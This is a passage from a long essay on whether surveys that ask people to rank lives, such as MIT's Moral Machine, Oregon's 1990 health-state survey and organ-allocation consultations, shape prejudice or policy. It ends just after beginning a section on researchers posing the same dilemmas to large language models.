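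This is fairly good evidence that a handful of forced choices does not cause a large, immediate change in prejudice, but much weaker evidence against a small one. A study with about 200 people in each group has a four in five chance of detecting an effect of around 0.28 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, the size that Rodrigues and colleagues found for health behavior, it would need nearly 2,000 people in each group.

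None of these researchers asked people to rank lives and then measured what they thought of those they had ranked low, and apparently nobody else has either. A simple experiment could randomly assign several thousand people to dilemmas about executives and homeless men, the same dilemmas with an option to treat both equally, or dilemmas in which the victims differ only in number. A month later, the researcher could ask all of them what they think of homeless people and invite them to give part of their fee to a shelter.

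The existing studies are a poor substitute for this experiment. Tetlock's participants mostly considered trades they already found repugnant, whereas many visitors to the Moral Machine may never have wondered whether a car should care about status, so they had a weaker conviction to reaffirm. Most research on the question-behavior effect concerns acts like voting or exercising, which people broadly agree are good. The study of immigrants comes closest, but it measured prejudice within minutes of the choices, which were about losing a green card rather than dying. Normalization would also probably build up over many exposures, which a single session cannot reproduce.

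### Questions that might hurt

Defenders of unpleasant questions often cite research on suicide. Many people once feared that asking about suicidal thoughts would cause them, and Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2005. They gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State one of two questionnaires, identical except that only one asked about suicide. Two days later, every student answered the suicide questions. Those who had seen them before were no more distressed than the others and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Students with depression or a past suicide attempt, who might be expected to be most vulnerable, showed no sign of harm either.

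Research on asking people about trauma is slightly less reassuring. Anna Jaffe and colleagues pooled about seventy samples of people who had taken part in trauma studies. They reported in 2015 that the questions caused some distress at the time, especially to people who had experienced trauma, but that the distress was not usually severe and most participants did not regret taking part.

These findings make it less likely that asking people to rank lives creates contempt in them or leaves them badly upset. But people are asked about suicide to learn about their own state, not whether they ought to be alive, and they may reasonably take the question as a sign that somebody wants to help. A homeless visitor to the Moral Machine sees a drawing of someone like himself beside an executive and has to say which of them the car should kill. He might find this more upsetting than a question about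 his own suffering, and nothing in the scenario suggests that anyone is concerned for him.

Researchers know little about how respondents from low-ranked groups feel about such questions. The study of immigrants included only white Americans, so it cannot show what it is like for a Muslim to choose between a Muslim and a Christian and then answer questions designed to measure resentment of Muslims. Averages can also hide distress within a small group. If two respondents in a hundred are homeless and both find the survey degrading, the average distress will hardly change.

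The experience probably also depends on the trait being ranked. A woman of eighty who spares the child may see this as generosity, because she is offering to give up a life like her own. A homeless man who spares the executive is less likely to see it that way. He can save the homeless character instead, but he still has to answer a question about whether people like him deserve to live.

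## What published rankings do to everyone else

Someone who has never visited the Moral Machine can still read in a newspaper that people would rather save an executive than a homeless man. Critics who say that surveys make ranking lives seem normal worry about such readers as well as about respondents. They argue that a published ranking changes readers' descriptive norm, their belief about what most other people think or do. Readers then feel freer, on this account, to voice the same view or act on it, and in time their own attitudes may follow. Any of these steps can fail. A reader who already assumed that most people look down on the homeless learns nothing new from the ranking, and another may believe it and be appalled.

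McDonald and Crandall (2015), in *Social norms and social influence*, separate descriptive norms, which are about what people do, from injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what other people approve of. The news that most visitors spared the executive is descriptive, but a reader could easily conclude that sparing him is also acceptable. Crandall and two colleagues found in 2002 that people's willingness to express a prejudice correlated with their group's norms as high as 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That doesn't show whether people copy their group's prejudices or the group's norms reflect what its members already feel.

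### Saying it in public

Experiments can separate the two. For *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin studied 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, but Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could tell participants either fact without lying. They then offered each participant an extra dollar to authorize a donation, at no cost to the participant, to a group that wants much less immigration, and quoted its founder's view that European-American culture needs a European-American majority. Half the participants read that only percentages would appear online, while the wording for the other half implied that other participants would see who had donated.

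| Fact that participants read | Donated when expecting privacy | Donated when expecting others to see |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about Trump made no difference to private donations, so it probably removed the embarrassment of people who were already hostile to immigrants rather than making anyone more hostile. Participants who read it also guessed that 50.1% of Pittsburgh voters agreed with two anti-immigrant statements, while those who read about Clinton guessed 42.6%. They made these guesses after deciding about the donation, though, so some may have exaggerated how common the view was to justify their decision.

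Bursztyn and colleagues also studied how people react to someone else's prejudice. About 1,800 Democrats divided two dollars between themselves and a person who had made the donation. When the donation was public, they gave the donor significantly more if they had read that Trump won the donor's area, apparently because they thought the donor might have given only to fit in with the neighbors. A published ranking could have both effects. A man who privately thinks homeless people matter less might say so at dinner after reading that most people spare the executive, and his friends might be slower to object.

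Still, an election counts real votes by one's neighbors, while the Moral Machine collected self-selected strangers' answers to an odd question about cars. McDonald and Crandall point out that people follow a group's norms more readily when the group matters to them. Results for a reader's own country might therefore influence that reader more than a worldwide average would.

A message about stereotypes is closer to a published survey result than an election is. Duguid and Thomas-Hunt, in *Condoning stereotyping* (2014), tested the common advice to put people on their guard by telling them that everybody stereotypes. According to Jarrett's *Why the message* (2015), participants who had read that "the vast majority of people have stereotypical preconceptions" then gave more stereotyped ratings of women, old people and obese people than participants who had read no such message. They also used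 more clichés when writing about an old person's day, and men who had read the message bargained harder against women. The Moral Machine also compares people by age and weight, two of the traits in these experiments.

One version of the message had the opposite effect. Men who read that most people try to overcome their stereotypes treated a female job candidate more fairly than men who read no message. Merely mentioning prejudice therefore didn't cause the harm; participants went along with whatever they thought was usual. But in all these experiments they responded soon after reading a blunt statement about most people, and a newspaper reader may have forgotten a ranking by the time it could affect their behavior.

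### Do private attitudes follow?

The last link is much less reliable. The table lists five cases in which people's idea of the norm changed and researchers also had some measure of what those people themselves thought.

| What happened | Perceived norm | People's own views |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh residents read that Trump had won locally | Anti-immigrant views seemed more common | No change in private donations |
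| Americans read that a ruling for same-sex marriage was likely | Support seemed more common | More favorable |
| The Supreme Court made that ruling in 2015 | Support seemed more common | No change |
| Trump won in 2016 | Prejudice against groups he had attacked seemed more acceptable | Less prejudice toward those groups |
| Trump won in 2024 | Prejudice against groups he had attacked seemed more acceptable | More prejudice toward those groups |

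Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied both marriage cases. In their experiment, described in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, more than 1,600 people read either that the Court was likely to rule in favor of same-sex marriage or that it was unlikely to. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that they then questioned another 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real decision. The real ruling is better evidence of what happens outside an experiment than the invented forecast, because people heard about it amid weeks of argument from both sides. It changed what they thought other Americans believed but not their own opinions. Paluck had seen something similar in Rwanda, where radio soap operas about friendship between Hutus and Tutsis made listeners more accepting of intermarriage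 without changing their attitudes to the other group.

The two election results come from Crandall's laboratory. After the 2016 election, according to Pacific Standard's *Trump's Election Made Bigotry More Acceptable*, supporters of both candidates thought it had become more acceptable to express prejudice against the groups Trump had targeted, but they reported less prejudice of their own. The researchers suspected that people were comparing themselves with a country that suddenly looked more bigoted. Arnold, Crandall and two colleagues repeated the study around the 2024 election. They asked 362 students before the election and another 261 afterwards about 128 social groups, and asked 188 other people to rate how harshly Trump had spoken of each group. This time, students both reported more prejudice against the groups he had attacked and thought it more acceptable, as much among those who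 leaned Democratic as among those who leaned Republican. The students came from one university, the study covered only a few weeks, and other events could have caused the change.

Larger surveys also disagree about 2016. BPS Research Digest's *Prejudice among Trump supporters increased after he became president* (2022) reports that prejudice rose among Trump's supporters and fell among his opponents. Hopkins and Washington, whose abstract Reason quotes, surveyed a panel of Americans thirteen times from 2008 to 2018. They found that prejudice among white Americans as a whole declined after the election, and ruled out even a small increase. Both results can be true if opponents changed more than supporters did. In that case, people responded to the same public signal in opposite ways, which an average would hide.

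Attitudes might also take years to catch up. Between 2004 and 2015, 35 American states legalized same-sex marriage, and anti-gay bias then fell faster in the states that passed the change themselves, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. Inverse reports that in the 15 states where same-sex marriage became legal only through the Supreme Court's ruling, bias had been falling but then began to rise. People seem to accept a new norm more easily from their own community than from outsiders.

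Crandall told Dolan (2026), in *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice*, that attitudes are "fairly difficult to change, but they're much easier to create". This is a reason to take the last link seriously for surveys about cars, because few people have an opinion about whether a car should consider a pedestrian's job, while most have one about immigration.

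Critics could still object to published rankings even if the rankings changed no one's private attitudes. A homeless man who hears more contempt in the street is worse off, even if the people shouting at him think no less of him than before and only feel freer to say it.

### How the Moral Machine's results spread

The Moral Machine's results page showed visitors what others thought. Awad and Dsouza, the site's two builders, write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they "engineered" it "to encourage sharing" and modeled it on personality quizzes. The site reached the front page of Reddit twice, and popular streamers filmed themselves playing it for their fans.

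The site's records could provide a rough test of the later steps in the chain. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that some users could fill in the optional survey, with its nine sliders, before they saw the results page, and others only afterwards. If seeing how they compare with other people makes users more willing to rank by status, those who saw the results first should have set the status slider further from equality. The test would be imperfect, because the results page also reminded users of their own choices, but it would have a very large sample and need no new data.

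When the Moral Machine results appeared in October 2018, The Verge's *Global preferences for who to save in self-driving car crashes revealed* (2018) joked under its headline, "Congratulations to: young people, large groups of people, and people who aren't animals". Inside Science reported that volunteers from Latin America, and from France and its current and former territories, "strongly preferred" to spare women, the young and the athletically fit. The researchers also published a website, the Moral Machine Results Visualizer, where anyone could compare countries' preferences.

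This is the most direct form of the chain's first link, since it tells readers what people like them think. It is also likely to mislead them. A reader who learns that the French strongly prefer to spare the fit will probably think French people want cars to do so, but the figures come from forced choices. If the chain works, publishing these figures would spread a norm that hardly anyone holds.

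### Did the project create its own dilemma?

The founders of MIT's Moral Machine project had described a social dilemma in which people think driverless cars should save as many lives as possible, but want to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, say the project is itself "largely responsible" for this dilemma, because it shows the public only cases in which saving the larger number seems right.

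Furey and Hill offer other cases in which it doesn't. Most people think a parent may refuse to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers onto the parent's own four children. And if a car must hit one of two vehicles, it seems wrong to aim at the one whose passenger is wearing a seatbelt because that person is more likely to survive. Furey and Hill argue that people who had thought about such examples would see that a car can protect its passengers and still be moral. Instead, the project has made these rare crashes the first thing people associate with driverless cars. Furey and Hill fear that the public will resist the cars for longer, and that people will die in ordinary accidents the cars would have prevented.

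Furey and Hill consider the objection that people had been discussing the ethics of driverless cars since at least 2012. They answer that attention "skyrocketed" around the project's launch in 2016 and that the project was the top Google result on the subject. But the first major crash of an autonomous vehicle and an American policy statement on the technology also came that year. Awad and Dsouza, who list these events, say they don't know how much the project and the debate amplified each other.

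The dates are a bigger problem for the charge. The Moral Machine went online on June 23, 2016, as a companion to a paper published that day in *Science*, which already reported the dilemma. The people whose answers the paper used had given them before the website existed, so the website can't have caused their conflicting preferences. The project may well have spread the dilemma, and Furey and Hill could be right that this has made people warier of the cars, but they give no measurements of public attitudes before and after.

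### When publication corrects a belief

If people copy what they believe others think, it matters whether those beliefs are accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues mention that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* describes it as typical, since people usually report more open attitudes than they attribute to society. Some of them no doubt overstate their own openness. But where the gap is real, publishing accurate survey results would make prejudice look rarer, and people who copy others would become less prejudiced.

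Bursztyn and two colleagues found an example in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men became about nine percentage points more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

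The question behind a ranking of lives strongly affects whether readers raise or lower their estimate of what the public wants. Suppose a reader guesses that 40% of people want cars to favor executives over homeless people. If she reads that visitors to the Moral Machine spared the higher-status side 68% of the time, she will probably raise her guess. If she reads that 84.7% of participants in Bigman and Gray's reworded study wanted cars to ignore status, she will have to lower it to about 15%. Both figures are accurate, and public opinion could be the same in both cases.

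Accurate reporting would help less with age. Many people want cars to spare children before the elderly, even when they can choose to treat everyone equally, so an accurate report would confirm the belief that people hold this preference. Whether that is harmful depends on whether readers take it as a judgment of old people's worth.

### The "senior death discount"

Readers can also believe a ranking and still revolt against it. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency was estimating the benefits of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to reduce pollution from power plants. Air pollution kills mainly older people, so the total depended a good deal on how the agency valued their lives. Alongside its usual estimate, the agency published an alternative in which it valued preventing a death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people 70 or older.

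The discount, about 37%, came from a 1980s British survey that asked people what they would pay to reduce their own risk of dying on the roads. Older respondents offered less. They were expressing a preference about their own safety, not an external preference, which is a preference about how other people should be treated. A 75-year-old woman who would pay less for a safer car may have a small pension or think she has fewer years to protect. She has expressed no opinion about what other 75-year-olds are worth, but the agency's economists turned answers like hers into a ranking by using them to value everyone her age.

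Opponents called the Environmental Protection Agency's age adjustment to the value of a life the "senior death discount", and older people complained about it at the agency's public meetings on aging and the environment. In May 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the agency, announced that it would stop adjusting for age. Later that month the White House budget office advised other agencies against such adjustments.

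Defenders of surveys can fairly point out that publication here led to a public defense of equal treatment and let people object to a calculation that officials might otherwise have made in private. But the protesters had advantages that homeless people lack. They voted in large numbers, had organizations to speak for them, and knew at once that the table was about them. Unlike a newspaper reader who dislikes the Moral Machine's results, they could also petition a government agency that was proposing to act on the figures.

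### An experiment on readers

None of this research tests whether publishing a ranking of lives changes anyone's attitude. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning 6,600 people to read one of three short, true news stories. The first would report how often visitors to the Moral Machine spared the higher-status side. The second would report how many people wanted cars to ignore status when they had that option. The third would describe driverless cars without ranking anybody.

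The researcher would ask how many people in a hundred want cars to favor executives, to test whether readers revise their descriptive norm. She would also invite them to sign a statement that hospitals should treat homeless patients last when beds run short, to test whether they become more willing to act. Half of each group would expect other participants to see their names, and half would expect privacy, as in Pittsburgh. She would have to vary the order of the guess and the invitation, in case one influenced the other.

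To test the last link, she would measure attitudes to homeless people anonymously and give participants a small bonus that they could keep or share with a shelter. She would repeat these measures after one month and six months, in a survey that appeared unrelated. With 1,100 people in each half-group, the study would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise in public signatures from 20% to 25%. With 2,200 readers for each story, it could detect a change in attitudes of 0.09 standard deviations, even if a tenth of them dropped out.

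If the first story raised the guesses and the number of public signatures but left private signatures unchanged, the ranking would have made contempt easier to express, as the news about Trump did. If it also lowered donations to the shelter six months later, critics would have their first direct evidence that publishing a ranking changes how people treat those at the bottom. Because the critics may be right, the researcher should show every participant the second story before the study ends.

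## Asking who should get organs and treatment

If a hospital has ten patients with kidney failure and only five dialysis machines, five patients will die whether or not anyone asks the public whose life should come first. A doctor or an official will choose which five, or the hospital will treat patients in order of arrival. Surveys are therefore easier to defend here than for driverless cars, which will rarely have to choose between lives. Still, the hospital doesn't have to choose by age, sex or income, because it could draw lots.

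### The Seattle committee

In 1961 the county medical society in Seattle appointed seven volunteers to decide which patients could use a new artificial kidney. The treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, the center had room for about ten people, and anyone it turned away would soon die. Alexander (1962) described the committee in *Life* magazine. Its members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. Doctors first screened the candidates on medical grounds and advised the committee to reject everyone over 45 and all children. The members then listed the factors they would consider, including age, sex, dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation and future potential.

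Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places and five candidates. The housewife pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best educations. The surgeon thought a small businessman's active role in his church showed character. The labor leader argued that a candidate's widow would find a new husband more easily with three children than with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

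Several members doubted that they should be choosing patients at all. The minister and the banker thought they had no right to make such decisions, and the surgeon had almost been ready to vote for a lottery. According to Governing, the committee chose 10 of the first 17 patients it considered, and the other seven died.

The best-known attack on the committee came in 1968 from the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier. They accused it of sparing people who resembled its own members, and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. They objected to what the committee did with its judgments, but the way the doctors put the question had also shaped those judgments. The doctors gave the members no guidelines, only files that mentioned jobs, children and church attendance, so the members used these. Jaques made the same complaint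 about visitors to the Moral Machine, who had to choose between strangers and relied on whatever they could see.

Congress ended most of this rationing in 1972 by making Medicare pay for nearly everyone with kidney failure. The ranking continues where treatment is still scarce. CBHD's *When Will We Ever Learn* describes a South African committee that applied social criteria to 2,442 patients who needed dialysis.

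### Oregon's telephone survey

Oregon tried to ration treatment in public. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for some transplants, which cost $1.1 million for about eleven patients a year, and spent the money on prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. Later that year the state refused to fund a bone marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia. He died when $80,000 of the $100,000 he needed had been raised. Roggin (1994) explains in *The “Oregon Plan” and the ADA* how the outcry led to a new plan. Oregon would extend Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people, to almost everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

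To judge how much each treatment helped, the commission needed to know how bad people thought various conditions were. In early 1990 interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to score conditions from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). They told respondents that the answers would help the state plan health programs. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), gives the questions and results. The table shows the share of a healthy life's value that respondents thought each condition took away, where 1 is all of it.

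| Condition | People who had not experienced it | People who had |
|---|---|---|
| In bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Trouble with drugs or alcohol | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Using a walker or one's own wheelchair | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Trouble learning, remembering or thinking clearly | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Wearing glasses or contact lenses | 0.08 | 0.04 |

OTA found twelve conditions for which the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. In all twelve, people with experience of the condition thought it less bad.

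The format of the questions affected some scores even more than experience did. Interviewers described losing consciousness from seizures or a coma as part of a much longer list of problems, and analysts measured only how much worse it made the rest. On average, respondents therefore appeared to think that it took away only 0.11 of the value of a healthy life. Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhea, which the analysts compared with good health, took away 0.37. Using a walker or one's own wheelchair, also compared with good health, took away 0.37 as well, but only 0.06 in an earlier Californian survey that used different wording and statistics.

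These scores affected disabled patients in two opposite ways. Suppose one treatment saves Ann's life and restores her to full health, while another saves Ben, who will always need a wheelchair that someone else controls. Ann's score rises from 0 to 1, but Ben's rises only from 0 to 0.44, so saving Ben appears to do less than half as much good. Curing Ben's disability, however, would add 0.56, and it would add more if people had a lower opinion of life in a wheelchair. OTA found that using the scores of people who had experienced a condition would usually move its treatment down the list, because those people saw less need to cure it.

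### What the government objected to

Oregon needed federal permission for its plan. Louis Sullivan, the secretary of health and human services, denied it in August 1992, a week after most of the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces Sullivan's letter and the department's legal analysis. According to the analysis, there were substantial indications that the survey data "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities".

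In the weeks before the refusal, Oregon's lawyers argued that the survey had only a limited effect on the list. The department answered with Oregon's own statistics. Replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, more than 50 services at least 50 places, and one service 161 places.

This test shows that the survey affected the ranking, but not how much of the effect came from bias. Giving every condition the same value removes prejudice against wheelchair users, but it also removes the reasonable view that paralysis is worse than needing glasses. The legal scholar Alexander Capron objected that the test falsely implies people would find all outcomes equally beneficial. OTA tried a more relevant test, replacing the average scores with those of people who had experienced each condition. On the list as it stood before the commission adjusted it by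 hand, this change would have moved 45 of the 709 services ten places or more, with three gaining funding and three losing it. By that measure, the bias was real but fairly small. The commissioners' own judgment had a larger effect, moving 40% of the services by at least 50 places.

The department told Oregon to redo the ranking without the survey or the commissioners' adjustments for "quality of life" and "ability to function", but it did not tell the state to stop asking people about disability. It also objected that the plan would pay for a liver transplant for most patients with cirrhosis but not for alcoholics, whose alcoholism counts as a disability. Oregon could still consider the cost of a treatment, how long it kept patients in the hospital and whether it prevented death.

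The department rejected any method that deliberately rationed care by linking disability to a lower quality of life, whoever supplied the scores, so interviewing only disabled people would not have met its objection. Even people who had depended on a wheelchair controlled by someone else rated that life at half the value of a healthy one, so saving Ben would still have counted for half as much as saving Ann.

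The Oregon survey asked respondents to imagine being ill themselves, like the British road-safety survey behind the "senior death discount". It never asked them to rank people, so a rule against asking people to rank lives would have allowed it, even though the commission later used the answers to set priorities among patients. OTA also describes a form of person trade-off, which compares patients directly, and notes that it is "offensive to some". Some people evidently objected to that question itself, but the federal government objected to the use of the Oregon answers.

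### How Oregon revised the list

Oregon submitted a new list in November 1992. The commission had dropped the survey and ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by how often they left patients without symptoms, and then by cost. The Clinton administration approved the plan on March 19, 1993, subject to 29 conditions. Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993) reports that 71 disability and other advocacy groups had written to the president opposing it.

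One condition was that Oregon stop ranking treatments by whether they left patients free of symptoms, since some disabled people will always have symptoms. The commission therefore ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by cost, and listed the few still tied alphabetically by diagnosis. It then moved some by hand, based on values such as prevention and maternity care, which had come partly from public meetings. Oregon still ranked treatments after dropping the survey, but medical experts and the commissioners had more influence over the order.

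### The rules on QALYs now

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) raise the same problem as Oregon's scores, because their health weights usually come from similar surveys. Since 2010, federal law has barred Medicare from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. A federal disability rule from May 2024 goes further. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) forbids organizations that receive federal health funding to use any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny people treatment or give them unequal access to it. The rule restricts what insurers and hospitals can do with survey answers, but researchers can still ask how bad people think blindness is and publish the results.

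Several states challenged the whole 2024 rule in court (*Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026). On August 31, 2026, the states and the Justice Department jointly asked the judge to strike down only some of its provisions. LeadingAge describes these as the parts that require services for disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. If that description is complete, the agreement would leave the ban on discounting life extension in place.

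Oregon passed its own restriction in 2024. An earlier bill had failed because the state health authority thought it too broad, according to The Lund Report's *Bill targets cost control technique critics call discriminatory*. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1508* bars the state's commission from relying on QALYs or similar measures when it decides how much a treatment is worth. The commission can still read a study that mentions QALYs if a staff member trained to spot bias first confirms that QALYs did not influence the conclusions the commission relies on, and the mentions are blacked out.

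Under the same law, the commission must consider research on which outcomes matter most to disabled people, including surveys of them. Oregon's legislators therefore objected to one use of survey answers, not to asking about disability. The commission's director notes in a presentation, *Changes to HERC statute* (Gingerich, 2024), that the commission can still use patients' reports of their own quality of life. Gingerich adds that the QALYs the commission used in recent years had mostly supported expanding coverage, so a ban may sometimes remove evidence that would have helped disabled patients.

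From January 1, 2027, Oregon must also stop refusing to cover treatments because of their rank on the list, although the list will still guide decisions about which treatments are medically necessary. According to *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026), the list has 641 lines in 2026, and the state funds 470 of them. Oregon estimates that covering the extra services will raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%. Spending a little more money makes part of the ranking unnecessary, as it did for dialysis in 1972, but a legislature cannot end a shortage of donated organs as easily by spending more.

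### Kidneys, lungs and ventilators

In 2011 a committee of the US transplant network proposed offering most donated kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. A 20-year-old's kidney can outlast a 75-year-old recipient, and a young patient who receives an old kidney may soon need another. The committee dropped the proposal because of the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which restricts unequal treatment by age in federally funded programs.

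The rules that took effect in December 2014 still use age. The network offers the best 20% of kidneys first to the 20% of adult candidates with the longest expected survival after a transplant, based on age, time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. Using age to predict survival is different from saying that old people deserve less, but a 70-year-old may still miss out on a good kidney because of it. Sex also helps to predict how long people live, but the network left it out of the formula. Its score for livers has given women extra points since 2023, because the previous score underestimated how ill many of them were.

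The network has also asked the public to help set priorities. In online exercises for lungs in 2020 and kidneys in 2022, participants compared pairs of goals, such as helping the sickest patients and giving priority to children, and said how much more important one was. Committees used the answers as advice when assigning points. Under the lung rules that began in 2023, a patient under 18 gets 20 of a possible 100 points. Participants could therefore influence how much youth counted, but they didn't compare men with women or executives with homeless people. This is evidence that an agency can consult the public about a real shortage without the comparisons that critics find most offensive.

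Rachel Freedman and colleagues went further in a study of kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. They first asked people which traits should matter, then had others choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, past drinking and general health. A healthy 30-year-old who had rarely drunk won 94% of comparisons, compared with 63% for a healthy 30-year-old who had drunk heavily and 56% for a healthy 70-year-old who had rarely drunk. The researchers turned these choices into weights for a matching program, but used them only to decide who would get a kidney when more than one set of exchanges allowed the largest possible number of transplants.

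COVID-19 made the choice more urgent, because hospitals feared running out of ventilators and beds. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues asked 193 online workers to choose between policies for allocating critical-care beds. Each policy had scores for efficiency and fairness based on British patient data, and respondents could say they were indifferent. A program chose each question based on the previous answers and allowed for inconsistent answers. This format meets Jaques's demand that researchers ask about policies rather than single cases. Respondents also did not have to pick which of two described patients should die, although the policy they recommended could still put older patients last.

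In April 2020, after complaints to the federal health department's civil rights office, Alabama agreed to stop using triage guidelines that could have denied ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. As in Oregon in 1992, the office objected to a rule for treating patients, not to asking questions about them.

### What people say, and whether they keep saying it

When researchers ask about saving lives, most people favor the young, often strongly. In 1994, Maureen Cropper and two colleagues reported the results of surveys of about 3,000 American households. The median respondent thought saving one 20-year-old was worth as much as saving seven 60-year-olds. Life expectancy doesn't fully explain this, because a 20-year-old American then had less than three times as many expected years left as a 60-year-old. Either respondents cared about something besides the number of years,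 or the question exaggerated their preference.

Fewer people defend ranking lives by sex or status, as Bigman and Gray found when they let respondents reject both traits. The Seattle committee's preference for respectable men with families therefore isn't a settled public view that a modern survey could confirm.

People also change their answers. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. For the controversial pairs, participants changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. A single survey would therefore have misrepresented some respondents on the questions where the public disagrees. Answers were even less stable in Oregon's interviews, where 38% of respondents contradicted themselves during a single phone call, for example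 by giving a condition a lower score after the interviewer had removed one of its problems. Half of the respondents in poverty did so, although they were the people most likely to depend on the plan.

Discussion and impartial thinking can also change people's views. Paul Dolan and two colleagues had 60 patients from doctors' practices in York, England, meet twice in small groups. At first about half wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and illegal drug users lower priority, but many changed their minds after talking it over. In two experiments about ventilators, Karen Huang and colleagues asked some participants to imagine that they did not know whether they would be old or young. This made older participants far more willing to save a younger patient, which suggests that the preference for saving the young is not just a prejudice of young people.

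Even a preference held by a stable majority may be unfair, and some philosophers think that preferences about how other people should be treated shouldn't count at all. Defenders of ranking by age therefore need an argument that doesn't depend on its popularity.

### A fair innings

The usual argument for giving priority to younger patients is called "fair innings", after a player's turn to bat in cricket. John Harris, who later called the Moral Machine immoral, set it out in *The Value of Life* (1985). On this view, everyone should have the chance to live a reasonable span, perhaps 70 years. Dying at 80 is a misfortune, but dying at 25 is also unfair, because the person has missed most of the span that the 80-year-old had in full, with some extra years.

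The fair innings argument differs from the aim of saving as many years of life as possible. If a doctor can give ten more years to either a 20-year-old or a 60-year-old, someone who only wants to maximize years of life has no reason to prefer either patient. The fair innings argument favors the 20-year-old, who has had 40 fewer years of life, but it doesn't imply that the 60-year-old is worth less.

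Age also differs from race and sex in that everyone's age changes. If a society always favors its young, everyone who lives long enough is favored first and disadvantaged later, but a society that favors white patients disadvantages black patients for their whole lives. This is why many philosophers think unequal treatment by age can be compatible with treating people equally over a lifetime.

Harris also objected that an 80-year-old may want to live as much as a 25-year-old does, and that neither knows how long the rest of life will be. If the doctor lets the 80-year-old die, the patient loses all the life he has left, and it is little consolation that he once had more. On this view, equal respect means giving equal weight to each person's wish to go on living, whatever their age.

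Age is also a crude measure of how much a person has got out of life. A woman of 60 who spent three decades in severe pain may have had less of a fair innings than a healthy man of 40. A hospital that tried to account for this would need to know how well each patient had lived, and a committee would soon be judging life stories as the Seattle members did. A strict cutoff at 70 would avoid this, but it would treat patients of 69 and 71 very differently for no good reason. Reducing priority gradually with age would be less arbitrary.

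Favoring the young evens out over a lifetime only if the rule lasts that long. Someone who was 20 in 1962 got no special priority then, and a hospital that adopted the fair innings rule today would put her near the back of the line at 84. The rule would disadvantage her even though she never benefited from it. A society that thought the rule was fair could reasonably accept this for a while, but old people would have some reason to call it discrimination.

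The economist Alan Williams, who defended the fair innings argument in the 1990s, saw that it might extend beyond age. Men die younger than women on average, and poor people die younger than rich people. If fairness means evening out how much healthy life people can expect, men and the poor may deserve some extra priority. Disabled people whose health has always been bad would also have a stronger claim on treatment, the reverse of how Oregon's scores treated Ben. One could reject the conclusion about men by comparing individuals instead of averages, since a man and a woman who are both 60 have each had 60 years.

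The argument doesn't support the other preferences that visitors to the Moral Machine expressed. It favors men over women and a homeless man over an executive when applied to averages, and neither person in each pair when applied to individuals of the same age.

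## Asking AI models to rank lives

The members of the Seattle committee could explain why they had favored a churchgoing businessman, but a hospital that used an AI model to sort its waiting list might never notice that the model favored some patients. Partly for this reason, researchers now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose life they would save. The models' answers are harder to interpret than people's, and it is less obvious whom the questions could harm.

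### The Moral Machine in words

A researcher can turn the Moral Machine's drawings into text: *A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill an elderly man. If it swerves, it will kill a boy. What should it do?* In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied on the Moral Machine's nine dimensions and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They measured the models' preferences on the same scale that Awad and colleagues used.

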